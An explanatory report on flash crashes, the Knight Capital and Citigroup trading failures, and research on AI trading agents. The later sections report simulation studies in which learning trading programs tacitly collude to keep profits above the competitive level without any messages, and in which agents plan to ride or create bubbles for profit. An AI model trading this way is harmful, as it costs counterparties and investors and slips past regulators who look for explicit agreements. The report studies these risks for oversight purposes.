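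Data analysts at Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the fund company's program always waited for buyers to come to it, which would have put much less downward pressure on prices. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had data on the company's trades, found that about half of its sell orders were market orders, which sell at whatever price is on offer.

None of the proposed causes seems to have been enough alone. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* says that firms like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble. High-frequency traders were in the market every day, and Sarao was on many days. Without Waddell & Reed's order, a crash of this depth at this minute probably would not have happened, but the order's effect depended on how few buyers were left and on programs whose settings the firm couldn't know.

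### Treasury bonds in 2014 and sterling in 2016

Two later episodes took place in markets that people had considered too large for this. On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rose back between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., a very large move for bonds in the absence of news. Five US agencies studied the trading records and published *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* in July 2015. They identified some background conditions, such as weak retail sales figures an hour earlier and investors hurrying to close bets on higher interest rates, but found no single cause for the twelve-minute fall and rebound.

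Bank dealers widened their spreads and at times stopped offering to trade on one side. High-frequency firms cut the size of their offers but still supplied most of the offers in the market, and they also did much of the aggressive buying and selling that moved the price. The agencies' report therefore supports neither the claim that fast traders leave the market in a crisis nor the claim that they calm it.

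Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, sterling fell about 9% against the dollar and recovered much of the loss within minutes. A committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements found no obvious cause, such as a mistyped order. It gave most weight to the time of day, when few people trade sterling. The staff on duty in Asia were less familiar with the currency and had less authority to take risks, so they were quicker to stop trading. The exchange in Chicago had also paused trading in sterling futures. Some programs in the main currency market used the futures price as a reference and stopped trading when it disappeared.

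The automatic pause probably helped in 2010, when it halted the market where the selling was concentrated. In 2016 it may have made matters worse by halting a smaller market that others relied on for information while the larger one went on trading.

### Whether very fast crashes have become more common

Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such events may belong to a "new normal". Large ones are too rare to count reliably, so researchers have looked for small ones. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for every case in which a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about 14 per trading day across the market. The pattern of these events changed when they lasted less than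 roughly one second. The researchers took this as a sign that machines trading too fast for people to react had begun to behave as a system of their own.

The count is solid enough, but the interpretation goes beyond it. The data do not identify the traders, and an event too fast for a person to react to may still begin with a person. Someone who clicks to sell a large block at any price will use up ten levels of a thin order book in a few thousandths of a second, even if no other program reacts. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined events of the same kind in four turbulent months and traced most of them to a special type of order that lets a trader sweep through one exchange's book without waiting for other exchanges to be checked. In their view, the usual cause is one large order in a small part of a market that is split across exchanges.

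Neither count measures today's rate, because both stop by early 2011, before US exchanges adopted price bands for individual shares and long before AI agents began to trade. On this evidence, sub-second price jumps were frequent in those years, but nobody has shown how many arose from feedback between programs.

*High-frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) came closer to identifying the mechanism, because its Nasdaq data marked which trades involved high-frequency firms. The study examined the most extreme 0.1% of ten-second price changes in 40 large shares during 2008 and 2009, about 45,000 in all. On average, high-frequency firms dampened these moves by trading against them, and there was little sign that the firms had triggered them. But when several shares had extreme price moves at the same time, the firms took more liquidity than they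 supplied. A firm that can absorb a shock in one share may reach its risk limit when shocks hit twenty at once, much as happened on 6 May.

On ordinary days, automation has made trading cheaper. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) studied the New York Stock Exchange's introduction of automated price quotes in 2003, which reached some shares months before others. Spreads narrowed as a result, mainly for large companies. Competition on speed offsets some of this gain. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured trading races in London and estimated that ending them would cut investors' cost of liquidity by 17%. These figures are averages, and a market with low average trading costs can still lose its liquidity in a single afternoon.

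#### Crashes before trading programs

On 28 May 1962 the Dow fell 5.7%, its largest one-day fall in points since 1929, and it regained the loss within days. People placed every order, by telephone or on the exchange floor. The ticker, which printed each trade's price for brokers around the country, was overloaded and fell far behind, so investors were deciding whether to sell on the basis of old prices. An SEC inquiry found no single cause and described something close to a feedback loop, in which falling prices, forced sales and fear reinforced one another.

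Automatic selling rules contributed to the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow lost 22.6% in a day. Many pension funds used a strategy called portfolio insurance, which required them to sell index futures as prices fell to cap their losses. Computers calculated how much to sell, and people carried out the trades in Chicago's trading pits. Each round of sales lowered prices, which triggered more selling. A person handled every one of these futures orders, but their job was to carry out the rule, and most of them did.

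These two cases are evidence that such crashes can happen without unattended machines. They do not show that automation makes no difference, because both unfolded over hours or days. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva compare five episodes from different periods, including 1929, 1987 and 2010, by estimating how far prices should have fallen given the amount sold and the market's liquidity at the time. The prediction is close for the 1987 crash. Prices fell less than predicted in 1929, when the selling was slower, and more than predicted in 2010. Kyle and Obizhaeva attribute both differences to the speed of selling.

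According to the staff report, the fund company at the centre of the 2010 crash had made another sale of the same size, 75,000 E-minis, in the previous 12 months. That sale took more than five hours and combined orders entered by hand with several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. It did not cause a crash. Because it was slower, involved more people and took place in a calmer market, the comparison does not show which of these differences mattered most. But a program with a price limit and a five-hour schedule could have slowed the 2010 sale without traders entering orders by hand.

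## One firm's faulty orders: Knight Capital and Citigroup

The crashes of 2010, 2014 and 2016 involved many firms' programs. A single firm can also disturb a market if its program works from a wrong figure, such as how many shares it still has to buy. The program follows its rule correctly and keeps trading, because by that figure the job isn't finished. Knight Capital, a US broker, lost over $460 million this way on 1 August 2012, while staff were at their desks. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London accidentally entered a sell order more than 7,600 times larger than intended, and part of it reached the market.

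### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, begins its account nine years before the failure. Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders (parent orders) into smaller ones (child orders) and sent these to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to an earlier place in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg could still start an order but could not detect when the order was complete and stop.

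In July 2012 Knight was adding code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for private investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The firm intended the new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a marker that determines which function the router runs. On 27 July Knight began installing the new code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work. The flag therefore started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

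A working router follows a simple loop:

shares still to trade = size of the parent order − shares already traded

For an order of 1,000 shares sent in lots of 100, the number left to trade should reach zero after ten lots. Without a count of the shares already executed, the router still has 1,000 shares to trade after ten lots, or ten thousand. The control loop had lost its sensor but kept its target and actuator. The fault was unrelated to gain or delay, and a slower version of the same rule would never have stopped either. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

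Power Peg processed only 212 customer orders that morning, but it turned them into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes, or roughly 19,000 per order and 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight did more than half of all the trading and the price moved by over 10%. Knight's effect on prices probably caused much of its loss, since a firm whose buying pushes up a share price has to sell later without that buying to support the price.

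Almost as soon as the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to a customer order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, nobody could quickly tell where these trades came from.

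The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a natural response to a fault that appears on launch day. This left those servers with the old, faulty code. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so the seven servers began running Power Peg as well.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. According to the SEC (2013), this was the agency's first case under a rule that requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to guard against erroneous orders.

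### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's failure began with a typing error. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a trader on a London desk that sells clients contracts tied to share indices and offsets the risk by trading the shares. On a UK public holiday, a client wanted to sell index futures, and the trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares as a first hedge. A spreadsheet tool that could have worked out the basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader used the order system directly.

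The system accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, creating a basket of about $444 billion because each unit was worth about $7,684.

The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. The system calculates this value by multiplying the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down and the system had substituted −1 for the missing price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, as the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

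| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| What the trader intended | – | $58 million |
| What the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Fixed limits in the order system stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets stopped | 7 | $7 billion |
| Reached the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Began to trade, then automatic checks suspended | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained free to trade until cancellation | 42 | $24.6 billion |
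| Shares actually sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The execution algorithm worked as designed. It spreads an order over the day to match the usual pattern of trading, so in just under 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of what it had received. That was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell all day. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA says only that the fall "coincided" with the sales, but an accidental sale of this size on a quiet holiday is the most likely explanation.

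The trader discovered the error partly by luck. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England's bank supervisor, the trader opened a risk screen at 09:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The screen showed a quickly growing bet of $800 million against the market, when it should have shown a holding of about $1.1 billion. The trader went back to the order system, found the mistake and cancelled the order at 09:10:30 after several attempts.

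Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined its London trading arm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine also covered four years of weak trading controls. In the same month BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, fined Citigroup's German trading arm €12.975 million for lacking effective limits on algorithmic trading.

### Warnings that staff missed or dismissed

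Knight's systems produced a usable warning an hour and a half before the faulty trading began. From about 8:01 a.m., orders for pre-market trading ran into the same installation fault, and an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The name should have looked odd to anyone who knew that Knight had retired Power Peg in 2003. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to find the fault after the market opened either.

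Citigroup's trader, by contrast, received the warnings on screen and had to respond before the order could go ahead. A single pop-up listed 711 warnings, with 18 visible without scrolling. Reading them all at two seconds each would have taken nearly 24 minutes. Most were soft blocks, which the trader could override all at once with one button, but 65 hard blocks, which a trader can't override, were mixed in with them. The warning that the whole basket exceeded $100 million would have been the most useful, but it was at the bottom of the list and, without the price feed, could not show the basket's value.

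Poor design was only part of the problem. After the long list, the system showed a short confirmation box with the number of orders and their total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK" even though the box correctly showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

Citigroup's traders had probably learned from experience that such pop-ups rarely mattered. In November 2020 a trader on the same kind of desk closed one that correctly warned of price limits on the orders, which a software change had added by mistake. The trader noticed the limits only when the orders were slow to trade. When asked, the trader said the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Citigroup's own auditors had reported three months earlier that nobody was checking whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks.

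The staff monitoring the orders did no better. The team that normally monitored the bank's own algorithmic orders was on leave, and one of its posts had been vacant for a year. The desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders, although the monitoring system showed that they all came from one trader. While those orders were trading, the desk phoned around the bank and searched newswires to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no answer and followed up four hours later.

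These cases can't show how often warnings work. A trader who reads a pop-up and corrects a typing error leaves nothing for a regulator to investigate, so enforcement documents mainly record the warnings that failed.

### Who could have stopped the orders

Nobody could have approved Knight's trades one by one at 1,500 a second, but 45 minutes was long enough to disconnect the router. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, disconnecting it after five minutes would have limited them to about $740 million instead of $6.65 billion. Knight's technicians could evidently control the servers, since they changed the software on them during the crisis. According to the SEC, they lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without that guidance, they tried to repair the router while it was still sending orders. Disconnecting it would have interrupted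 service to Knight's other customers, which would have been hard to justify if the fault had turned out to be small.

At Citigroup, the trader always had the authority to cancel the whole basket, and could have done so at the list of warnings or at the confirmation box, but only did so later. The trader misunderstood the order, and the monitoring teams had alerts that could have corrected the misunderstanding but didn't contact the trader. Once the trader understood the problem, stopping the order still took up to three and a half minutes. At its average pace, the algorithm would have sold roughly $350 million of shares in that time.

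Both failures therefore count against the claim that automated trading is dangerous because it removes people. Knight's staff watched the positions grow and then made the fault worse, and at Citigroup a person created the error and approved it twice. But a person also stopped the Citigroup sale, after the automatic checks had left 42 orders free to trade. That person had time to notice the error only because the algorithm was selling gradually instead of sending everything at once.

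### Controls that would have worked

Regulators identified several controls that the firms lacked or had set too loosely. Some of these controls depend more than others on someone acting at the right moment.

| Control | Firm | Likely effect | When a person must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest Power Peg after the 2005 change | Knight | Could have revealed the missing count | Years before |
| Have a second technician check the installation | Knight | Could have prevented the failure | Days before |
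| Monitor the error emails | Knight | Could have prevented the failure | Within 90 minutes |
| Compare orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Knight | Could have stopped the excess orders early | Not during trading |
| Stop orders when the firm's total position passes a limit | Knight | Would have capped the position | Not during trading |
| Block any basket above a set total value | Citigroup | Would have stopped the whole basket | Not during trading |
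| Block orders above 95% of a share's average daily volume | Citigroup | Would have stopped every order | Not during trading |
| Suspend a share after a 5% price move instead of 15% | Citigroup | Would have reduced the sales | Not during trading |
| Pass on the 284 alerts | Citigroup | Could have led to earlier cancellation | Within minutes |

Automatic limits can stop orders before anyone understands the fault. If Knight's positions had grown at an even rate, they would have passed $100 million in about 40 seconds, long before anyone could have traced the orders to the eighth server. Citigroup already had both blocks that would have stopped its basket, but neither applied to the trader's order. Its New York desk had used a block on total basket value since 2013, and London applied the 95% block only to orders that bypassed the selling algorithms. Citigroup extended both to the London desk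 within two weeks.

Knight had an earlier chance to add a general limit. In October 2011 one of its desks mistakenly traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system and a checklist but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, so the changes did not prevent the next accident.

Limits can also lapse without anyone noticing. Citigroup raised the price-move threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it until after the accident two years later. Citigroup's traders also changed a size limit in a separate system that quotes prices to clients, about 985 times in 14 months, without the required approval. Only 31 of those changes were increases.

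A fault at Citigroup in May 2021 came closest to repeating Knight's. Four months earlier, staff had asked for some checks in its order router to be removed because they duplicated checks elsewhere. Because of a software bug, removing them also switched off the check for duplicate orders. The router then began sending orders for one share at about 600 a second. The monitoring teams didn't notice because their alerts came from the check that was off. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and by 14:45 Citigroup's technicians had obtained the trading desk's approval and cancelled the parent order. By then the router had generated 1,066,493 orders. The PRA found that Citigroup had been testing its controls one system at a time, never following a trade through all the systems.

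Firms have since improved some of their record-keeping. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, published in August 2025, found that most of the firms it examined kept complete lists of their algorithms. Such a list helps with forgotten code like Power Peg only if it includes programs no longer in use. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported in November that the regulator had again found failures that led to undetected gaps in monitoring and unintended trading positions at banks.

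## AI agents that trade

Knight's router and Citigroup's selling algorithm followed rules that people had written, so investigators could later identify the missing count or the wrong field. Some newer trading programs have no such rules, though they are still closed loops. Some learn to trade from their own profits and losses, while others send news and prices to a language model and place whatever order it returns. Researchers have tested these programs mainly in simulated markets and have reached different conclusions about whether they would make real markets calmer.

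### From written rules to learned ones

The program that sold futures in the 2010 crash followed a one-line rule to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. Anyone who read the rule could have calculated how much the program would sell at any trading volume, including an extreme one.

A trader built by *reinforcement learning* starts without a rule. Its designers supply a set of possible orders and a reward, usually profit, and the program tries the orders out over many rounds. For each market situation it keeps an estimate of what each order earns, which it corrects after every trade. In the simplest form of the method:

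new estimate = old estimate + a × (latest profit − old estimate)

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to the latest result. The program usually picks the order with the highest estimate, but sometimes tests another at random. The final estimates serve as a trading rule, but they depend on which other traders were in the market during training. If those traders change their behaviour, the rule may no longer fit.

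An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions by itself. If the model is a language model, its input is a *prompt*, a text containing its instructions and current prices, news and holdings, and its answer contains the order. Nobody has to train the model to trade, because its developer has already trained it on enormous amounts of text, much of it about investing. A firm can read the prompt but can't deduce the orders from it, so it has to run the agent on many inputs and look at the results.

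*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a hypothetical hedge fund that trades on news using another company's model. If the supplier upgrades the model, the fund's trades can change even though the fund has altered nothing, and no alarm goes off because every part of the system still works. Knight's failure also began with a change that nobody tested, but Knight had made that change itself.

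### How far firms let agents trade

Few professional firms let an AI agent place its own trades. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the Bank's joint survey with the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them answered the detailed questions about agents.

| Use of AI agents | Share of the 105 firms |
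|---|---|
| Any agents in use | 80% |
| Agents that support a person's decision | 80% |
| Agents that act within preset rules | 46% |
| Agents that need a person's approval for some actions | 22% |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Agents for sensitive tasks such as trades or payments, now or within a year | At most 9% |

Two per cent of the 105 firms is about two. The firms described their own practices. The most common agents help with office work and programming. Ordinary execution algorithms have traded for years without anyone approving each order, so the low figures reflect caution about AI agents in particular.

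JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to a Financial Times report that the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) relayed in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). A week later, traders told Risk.net that they expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while, as St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*. Traders have an interest in that forecast, but it agrees with the firms' plans for the coming year.

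Private investors may hand trading decisions to AI agents sooner than large banks do. Robinhood, a US broker popular with private investors, listed agentic trading among 17 new products on its results call in October 2026, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the call. A product launch is weak evidence of how much money agents manage. But a private investor has no risk department to watch an agent's orders, so the caution of large banks is a poor guide to how people will supervise these accounts.

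Formal rules for AI are also patchy among money managers. Aldridge and Krawciw examined the regulatory filings of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI, and only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it.

### Why separate firms may act alike

In herding, many traders take the same action because they follow one another. Firms that feed the same news into the same model with similar instructions can also buy or sell at the same time, even without watching each other.

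A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 firms each buy or sell one contract, with even odds. If their choices are independent, most purchases and sales cancel out, and the typical imbalance is the square root of 100, or 10 contracts. If the choices of any two firms have a correlation of ρ, then:

typical imbalance = √(100 × (1 + 99ρ))

At ρ = 0.2, a mild resemblance between firms, market makers have to absorb an imbalance of about 46 contracts. This is more than four times the imbalance at ρ = 0, even though no firm trades more. At ρ = 1, the imbalance is all 100 contracts.

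Many financial firms share suppliers. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 63% of industry respondents had internal workflows built on other companies' general-purpose AI models, most often OpenAI's. In the UK survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly important, up from 35% two years earlier, though the mix of firms had changed. Only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of these outside systems, according to 凤凰网. These figures cover uses of AI from customer service to fraud detection, so they are poor evidence of how similarly firms trade. Two firms with the same model can trade differently if they have private research, different clients or different risk limits.

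Human decisions can also lead separate firms to trade alike. Aldridge and Krawciw recall August 2007, when one or more large funds that picked shares by computer had to sell quickly. Their sales moved prices and caused losses at many other funds that had no formal connection to them but had independently built similar portfolios. If many firms rent the same AI model, they could become similar faster and with less effort.

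### Collusion without an agreement

Traders who know that a share is underpriced are tempted to limit their buying, because it raises the price. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and every thousand shares they buy between them raises the price by $1. Everyone pays the final price.

| | Trader A buys | Trader B buys | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
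| Both compete | 4,000 | 4,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | 3,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Only B holds back | 4,500 | 3,000 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

Both traders earn more if both hold back, but either could earn even more by abandoning this restraint for one round. If they trade repeatedly and one trader's breach leads to competition from then on, that trader gains $2,250 once and loses $2,000 in every later round. Holding back is then the better choice for any trader who cares enough about future profits. Whoever sells to them is worse off, as is everyone who relies on the price, because the price closes only half of the $12 gap when the two hold back, compared with two-thirds when they compete.

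In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated informed traders using programs that learn from rewards. According to Aldridge and Krawciw's summary, the programs sustained profits above the competitive level without any agreement, communication or intent.

One route is a *price-trigger strategy*, which resembles the arithmetic above. The programs trade gently while the price stays in its usual range and aggressively after it leaves that range. The aggressive trading punishes a rival that has traded too much. Because the price triggers the punishment, the programs don't need to exchange messages.

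The other route is an error in learning. Suppose cautious trading earns $60 a round, while aggressive trading earns $70 on average but swings between a gain of $270 and a loss of $130. A program with a = 0.2 has the correct estimate of $70 for aggressive trading and then has one bad round. The estimate becomes 70 + 0.2 × (−130 − 70), or $30. The program now ranks cautious trading higher, and because it updates its estimate for aggressive trading only when it trades aggressively, the $30 can last a long time. An estimate that is too high is corrected sooner, because the program keeps choosing that option and updating the estimate. Random trials correct some of the low estimates, but designers usually reduce the trials as training goes on. Profits vary most on large orders, so programs in separate firms tend to make the same mistake and all become too cautious.

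In both cases the programs respond too little to their information, and in the simulated market prices became less informative and liquidity worsened. A person who approved every order would be unlikely to notice, because they would see a program buying 3,000 shares when 4,000 might have been more profitable, and no firm's records would contain a plan to collude.

This collusion may not last in a real market. A learning program needs many rounds under stable conditions to learn to collude, and any new firm that spots the remaining price gap can profit by trading on it. The simulations do establish that collusion doesn't require communication, which matters for regulators who look for messages between traders.

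### Do language models follow the crowd?

Following other traders can be sensible. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $100 or nothing, with even odds, and each trader has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The price stays at $50. Two people with favorable hints buy. A third person has an unfavorable hint, but it cancels only one of the favorable ones, so the chance that the share is worth $100 is 70% and buying still makes sense. Everyone after that is in the same position. Economists call this an *information cascade*. If both early hints were wrong, which happens 9% of the time, all the later buyers are wrong too.

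Traders have much less reason to copy earlier buyers when the price adjusts. After two purchases on good hints, the chance that the asset is worth $100 is about 84%, so a market maker would charge $84. The third person, whose own estimate is $70, should now sell, because their private hint is the only information that the price does not yet include.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat an experiment of this kind that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals in 2009. The models received instructions that mirrored the professionals'. Hansen and Lee averaged the results of four models from 2024 and early 2025 (two versions of Anthropic's Claude, one of Meta's Llama and Amazon's Nova Pro).

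The models traded on their private hints in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They ignored their hints in favour of the trading history in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and when they did so they traded against the trend. The models' written explanations showed that they gave too little weight to other people's trades, even when those trades contained useful information. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximise profit, the models followed the trading history where this was profitable, but remained reluctant to join a crowd.

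Hansen and Lee also varied the colours of the hints, which were neutral in the original experiment. Using green for good news and red for bad changed little. When they swapped the two colours, very few of the models' decisions were rational, even though the instructions stated what each colour meant. The models had learned a human association from their training text, and it overrode the instructions.

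The main result is reassuring about herding in the strict sense, but it is only weak evidence about whether firms would trade alike, because each simulated trader had its own private hint. Firms that subscribe to the same news service and use the same model have much less private information, so each agent could trade on its own information and still place the same order as the others. Hansen and Lee set this risk of shared models aside as a separate subject. The colour experiment suggests one way it could arise, since a misreading that comes from common training text would affect many firms at once.

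Ross, So, De Simone, Pozniak and Lo (2026) found that more capable models act more alike. This similarity lowered risk when the models had good information and raised it when they shared a falsehood.

Both effects follow from simple probabilities. If 100 independent traders are each right 60% of the time, a majority will be wrong only about 2% of the time. If they are replaced with 100 copies of a much better trader that is right 90% of the time, the copies will all be wrong together 10% of the time. Each firm has good reason to switch to the better trader, but after they all switch, the market makes the wrong call five times as often. A plausible false news story is the obvious danger, because it reaches every copy at the same moment.

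### Bubbles in simulated markets

Economists have used one kind of laboratory market since the 1980s because people so often produce bubbles in it. In the version researchers adapted for language models, each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earns 5% interest each round, and each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal odds, for an average of 0.7. At the end, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. A share is therefore worth 14 throughout, because its average dividend is 5% of that price, the same return as cash. A trader who pays 20 earns an average of only 3.5% in dividends and will usually end up worse off than if they had kept the cash, unless someone else buys the share for even more.

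In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran this market three times for each of six models. Each run lasted 30 rounds and used 20 copies of the same model. They also ran 19 markets with people. The typical gap in this table is the square root of their reported mean squared error.

| Traders | Typical gap between price and true value of 14 | Closest pattern, in the study's judgement |
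|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Rational |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Rational |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Erratic |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Human |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Human |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Human |
| People (average price) | 20.7 | – |

Henning and colleagues concluded that language models price assets sensibly and do not reproduce human markets. The table supports this for the size of the errors, since even the worst model's were only a quarter as large as people's. The price patterns were more varied, with prices rising and then crashing in the Grok-2 and Mistral markets, rising without a crash in the GPT-3.5 markets, and falling well below 14 before recovering in the Gemini markets.

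The study also mixed all six models in one market, with four copies of each. Prices stayed near 14 in two of the three runs and formed a noticeable bubble in the other. Three runs are too few to estimate how often this happens. If bubbles formed in a third of such markets, three runs would still show none 30% of the time, so the calm single-model markets are not strong evidence of safety. In the mixed markets, the models' average final wealth ranged from 669 to 690. An agent that never traded would have finished with about 674 from interest, dividends and the final buyback, so trading hardly changed any model's average result.

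In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion using almost the same market. They tested fourteen newer models in markets of either 20 copies of one model or 12 copies each of two, for 20 rounds after three practice rounds. The agents tended to sell shares that had gained and keep those that had lost, a human habit called the disposition effect. They also based their price forecasts heavily on recent price changes. This can create positive feedback, in which a price rise leads to higher forecasts, which lead to purchases and another rise.

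Ouyang and Sui found that the agents acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do. Earlier studies found that people's trades follow their stated expectations only weakly, perhaps because of inertia, inattention or trading costs. The agents showed little of this sluggishness, which lowers the gain in a control loop. During bubbles, they wrote that they planned to buy as prices rose and sell before they fell.

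The trading rules are nearly identical, so they can't explain why the studies sound so different. Market length probably doesn't explain it either. Interest and dividends accumulate, so the average cash per share grows from 25 at the start to about 89 after 20 rounds and 155 after 30. This gave the longer markets of Henning and colleagues more money to inflate a bubble.

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies measuring different things. Henning and colleagues asked whether prices strayed as far from the true value as they do in human markets. Ouyang and Sui asked whether the agents' choices followed the same patterns as people's, which can occur in small bubbles as well as large ones. The models differ too. The newer models' notes included plans to ride bubbles, which makes it less likely that better models will stop speculating, even though GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the 2025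 study, strayed furthest from the true value.

Prompts also affect the size of bubbles. Instructions that Ouyang and Sui wrote to suppress particular habits made bubbles significantly smaller, and instructions to encourage the same habits made them larger. Because the researchers altered the prompts deliberately, this is strong evidence that the prompts caused the change. They suggest that regulators could require stabilising instructions, but a firm that expects to sell before the crash would have a reason to resist them. If every firm used the same required text, their agents might also become more alike.

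Planning gives a trader another way to profit from a bubble. Suppose a share price starts at $100, rises by $1 with each share bought and falls by $1 with each share sold, and *feedback traders* buy whenever the price has just risen. A program buys ten shares at an average of $105, leaving the price at $110. The feedback traders then push it to $118, and the program sells its ten shares at an average of $113, making $80. Without the feedback traders, it would have sold at an average of $105 and made nothing. A program that looks two steps ahead would make the first purchase, but one that judged each order only by its immediate result never would, because the purchase costs more than the shares are worth.

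Dou (2026) simulated learning traders with a planning component. According to Aldridge and Krawciw, when feedback trading was strong, these traders settled on strategies that created bubbles and profited from them, which made the market more fragile. In another 2026 study by Dou and colleagues, traders learned from noisy signals about a bubble. In some market conditions they failed to coordinate and prices were stable, while in others they learned to ride the bubble together. More foresight can therefore make each trader more successful but the market less stable, depending on who else is trading.

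### From simulations to real markets

The laboratory markets leave out much of what drove the crashes in real ones. In the bubble experiments, all the agents submit their orders together and one price settles the round, so no trader can be faster than another and no market maker can withdraw during a fall. Ouyang and Sui's agents could not borrow or sell shares they did not own, which rules out forced selling like that of August 2007. They traded a single asset whose value anyone can calculate, whereas a company's shares have no agreed value. The experiment is also famous enough that the models' training text probably included it.

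Real firms would also give their agents private data, position limits and a supervisor, any of which could make trading safer or just different. Researchers can use the simulations to identify a mechanism and test what strengthens it, as they did by changing the prompts, but the simulations don't show how likely a crash is, because that depends on how many firms use similar agents and how much money they control.

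BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The BIS is building it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, and the work was still under way in June 2026. The project will compare, under the same conditions, these managers with others that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to see how the language models interpret information, divide money between assets and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. Without the fixed-rule managers, an observer could not tell whether the models traded alike because of how they work or because of the market. The project deals with portfolio choices, so it will probably reveal more about shared judgements than about feedback within a few milliseconds.

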